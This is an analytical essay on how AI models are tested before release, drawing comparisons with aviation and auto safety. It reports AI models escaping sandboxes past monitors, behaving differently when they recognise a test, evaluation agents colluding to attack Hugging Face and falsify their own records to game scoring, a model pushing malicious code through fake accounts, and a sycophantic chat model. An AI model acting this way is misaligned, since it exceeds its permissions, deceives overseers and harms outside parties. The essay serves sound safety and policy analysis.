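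Safeguards can also block harmless requests, much as automatic braking systems can brake for obstacles that aren't there. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The reduction is easy to check by counting blocked requests, but the strength of the safeguards is harder to verify because it depends on what future attackers try. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that passed their designers' own tests.

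Alignment tests examine whether a model does what its developers intend and stays within the limits they set. In one test, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Pogorelec reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Another test is an automated audit, in which one AI model puts the tested model through invented situations and another scores the transcripts.

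This resembles the stress tests of ACAS X, but those relied on radar records of how pilots really fly. Nobody has a comparable record of what people will ask a new model to do. The 3.1% figure is therefore useful for comparing Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would break out of a sandbox in ordinary work.

Two outside organisations also tested the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this judgement mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot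 of the model.

The other tester was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its involvement is voluntary, and Anthropic released the September version without sending it to AISI, the first time it had skipped this step (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Aircraft makers, by contrast, need FAA approval for every model.

Anthropic then made the release decision itself. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. But he objects to Anthropic's decision that the model did not reach the threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was already making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its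 threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Boeing also helped judge its own design, but the FAA had written the categories and could refuse the certificate. Anthropic writes the thresholds, interprets the evidence and decides whether to release. It publishes much of the evidence, so critics like Mowshowitz can object, though usually only after customers have the model.

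### Too many uses to test

SMIRK's safety case covers one kind of road in a simulator. Anthropic can't define an equivalent operating domain for a model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

Engineers can't rate a general-purpose model's hazards by severity, exposure and controllability without a specific use in mind. For example, a model might state a drug dose that is ten times too high. If a pharmacist reads the answer, the error is severe but controllable. If an infusion pump's manufacturer has connected the model directly to the pump, nobody has a chance to correct the error. The model and the mistake are the same in both cases, but only the manufacturer knows that the pump needs a much stricter check.

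Heavy use creates a second difficulty. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 typical requests and get no harmful answers. By the 3/p rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 3,300 requests produces a harmful answer. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that still allows up to 30,000 harmful answers a day, even if the test requests resemble real ones perfectly. To lower the limit to one a day, testers would need 300 million requests without a harmful answer, and a person or program would have to judge every answer correctly.

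Most of a model's harmful answers would do far less damage than a plane crash, and people ignore or correct many of them, so a developer may reasonably accept thousands of small mistakes a day. But a customer who wants to use the model in a safety-critical system can't rely on that judgement, because the developer based it on an average over all uses.

### Right once and right every time

Average accuracy also hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It grouped the questions into families of four, each with one original and three close variants.

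The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

The model's errors cluster on particular questions, so asking again or taking a vote among several answers will help less than the average accuracy suggests. If the errors were independent, a model that got 97% of single answers right would get all 16 answers to the same question right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is much higher. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

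Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks, and the scores exaggerate how often the models fail at simple things. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models on one try. Each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure.

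### Models that recognise a test

The tests described so far assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Unlike a brake, a language model can respond to signs in its input that the situation is artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

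A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic tried to measure how often behaviour does change, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the results. The tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts from the automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

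Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The size of that difference greatly affects how the other results should be read. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 runs out of 100 and misbehaves in two runs. If suspicion makes no difference, the model will misbehave in about 2% of real uses. If suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, both cases must have come from the ten runs in which the model suspected nothing, and the rate in real use could be 20%.

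The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have both studied why newer Claude models behave better than Mythos 5, and that they disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being evaluated. Both could contribute. The fall is too large to dismiss, but treating all of it as an improvement in safety would be rash.

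Emissions regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. European regulators responded by also measuring emissions on public roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written that behaviour deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model, however, can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

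Giving the new model recorded real tasks would be the equivalent of a road test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites work on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such tests should look less artificial than invented scenarios, but they can include only the kinds of work that people gave to earlier models.

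Developers also use run-time monitors, usually a second AI model that reads the first model's actions and written reasoning. AISI tested a monitor that saw only the actions by telling models to try to escape a simulated sandbox. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused at the same rate in the least protected one, about one in six runs there ended in an undetected escape. The tested version of Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off.

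Reading a model's reasoning text gives a monitor more evidence, but models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour would take long reasoning or be hard to hide. However, monitoring becomes weaker as models improve, so it is a poor basis for a long-term safety argument.

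### An evaluation that attacked an outside company

In July 2026, a pre-release test itself caused harm. To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

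Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, all small.

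METR is an independent investigator, but its account has limits. Its team had only six days at OpenAI, worked from records that missed a small part of the activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also says it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its conclusions.

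Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of a test that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of AISI's evaluation in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no harm, according to AISI (2026).

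AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In four other incidents, Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's error connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and that Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million. Meta and Google have reported test incidents of their own.

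Uber's crash in Tempe showed that testing among the public can kill someone. Carmakers use closed tracks for dangerous tests, and a sandbox should do the same job for software. AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This kind of capability test needs its own hazard analysis because the model runs without its usual safeguards while testers try to find out how much damage it can do.

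A sandbox with no connection to real systems is safer, but it gives the model more signs that it is being tested. Testers will probably have to start in a closed environment and give the model more access only after it behaves well there. Safety work also has to start before testing, because the models in these incidents acted on the real world while their developers and testers were still evaluating them.

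### Three views of what should replace a missing standard

Mythos 5.2 does not fit the four conditions for checking first well. Anthropic can't state the required behaviour for uses it doesn't know about, and its tests are uncertain evidence about those uses. The systems tested also differ from those in use, since METR tested an early snapshot, AISI tested a version without safeguards, and customers add their own instructions and tools to the released model. The fourth condition holds clearly for catastrophic misuse, where weeks of delay do little harm by comparison, but less clearly for everyday mistakes in a product that helps many people. Safety specialists and developers draw different conclusions from this.

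Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has also worked on nuclear plants, thinks that AI should meet existing standards. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse alignment with safety. A model can follow its developer's intentions and still be unsafe in a particular system, so assessments should evaluate the system within a defined operating domain. If nobody can define that domain, the system has not been shown to be safe. *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argues that AI companies have replaced strict, established limits on risk with weaker ones of their own, using talk of an arms race as justification.

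This argument is hard to rebut when a general-purpose model controls a pump or a weapon. The pump was safety-critical before anyone added AI, and the reasons for checking it strictly still apply. The argument is less useful as a guide for a chat service that people can use for anything. Under Khlaaf's approach, developers would define narrower uses and assess each one, so they could not sell one model for every purpose on the basis of a single set of tests.

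*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can adapt one of the older methods, the safety case. A safety case doesn't prescribe particular tests, so it can accommodate a technology that is still changing, and it makes the developer responsible for arguing that the system is safe. The paper acknowledges that researchers still have much to work out before safety cases can substantially inform decisions.

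Others have since drafted parts of them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, builds a test task for each, and shows that the model fails them. This argument no longer holds once a model passes the tasks, as the strongest models of 2026, which find and exploit flaws in real software, already have.

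Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), updated by the Mythos 5.2 system card, comes close to a full safety case for misalignment. It makes eight main claims, some with subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has not noticed. A third is that if such misalignment does exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

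The structure improves on a list of test scores because a critic can attack one claim and see what else depends on it. However, the ratings are words, so nobody can combine them into a risk and compare it with a limit. The claims also share a weakness, since a model that recognises tests could undermine both the evidence that it has no hidden abilities and the evidence that it is aligned. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, which may find mistakes but is even less independent than a review by Boeing's employees.

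OpenAI relies more on learning after release, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that laboratory tests can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so it releases models gradually and learns from their use. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that advanced AI will arrive as a series of increasingly capable systems. On this view, releasing each system prepares the company and society for the next one better than withholding it would.

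If a developer sent 1% of 100 million daily uses to a new model, it would see a million uses in one day, a hundred times as many as in a test of 10,000 requests. These would also be real uses, which laboratory tests cannot fully imitate.

Developers learn from a release only about the failures that someone notices. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, and OpenAI overruled some expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. After the release, users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is how supporters of iterative deployment say the process should work.

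OpenAI's approach suits harms that are small, visible and reversible. It doesn't suit a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure could be catastrophic, or a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them. Staged releases in safety engineering also have a pass mark for each stage, which OpenAI's approach allows but doesn't require.

### What other regulated fields suggest

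Microsoft asked experts from eight fields how they test new products. The resulting 2025 paper, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, divides most of the fields into two groups. Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have strict tests before use. These tests give strong assurance, but they are expensive and slow to adapt, and many were introduced after well-documented failures. In cybersecurity and bank supervision, where conditions change constantly, officials use tests more to learn about risks than to decide whether a product may go on sale.

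The experts agreed that every testing system trades safety against other aims, such as speed and innovation, and that early choices are hard to undo. In pharmaceuticals, one drawback is that the emphasis on testing before approval can lead to less monitoring afterwards.

Microsoft finds genome editing and nanoscience the most instructive comparisons for general-purpose AI. The risks in both fields depend so much on the application that experts struggle to set general limits. Microsoft concludes that rules should be flexible and suited to each use, and that developers should test whole systems as well as models. It sells AI products and has an obvious interest in flexible rules. Still, its main finding is close to Khlaaf's, that nobody can judge a model's risk without knowing its use. When the use is unknown, Khlaaf would withhold the claim of safety, while Microsoft would continue to release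 models and improve the tests.

### What the law requires before release

No major Western jurisdiction requires a developer to prove that a general-purpose model is safe before releasing it.

| | What the developer has to do | Whether officials can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Nothing by law; an order of June 2026 invites early government access | Not under the order, but they have used export controls |
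| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | No power of approval |
| European Union | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
| United Kingdom | Nothing; AISI tests models by agreement | No power of approval |

The American order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly rejected licensing. The framework has been less voluntary in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model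 Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that this amounts to licensing.

The government has shown that it can take a model off the market, but The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore can't know what evidence would satisfy the government, whereas the FAA publishes its rules before an applicant starts work. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government is checking for the right dangers.

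The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as medical software. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, use outside evaluators in most cases, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release.

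The code includes most of what a safety engineer would want to see. But the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The Commission gained the power to enforce the law against such models only in August 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter American rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

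These proposals would cover the period before release, when the July incidents occurred. Most current rules leave that period to the companies. Evaluators inside a company could also see the final model and internal records, whereas METR had an early snapshot and what Anthropic chose to share.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026), meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. That worry is reasonable if small developers have to pay for the same tests, but the plan is aimed at the few companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic would be one of the first to face the limits. Other critics doubt that waiting achieves much. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December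 that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A short delay is more useful if the developer runs a check that could change the decision, and Amodei's plan would give the government the power to act on the result.
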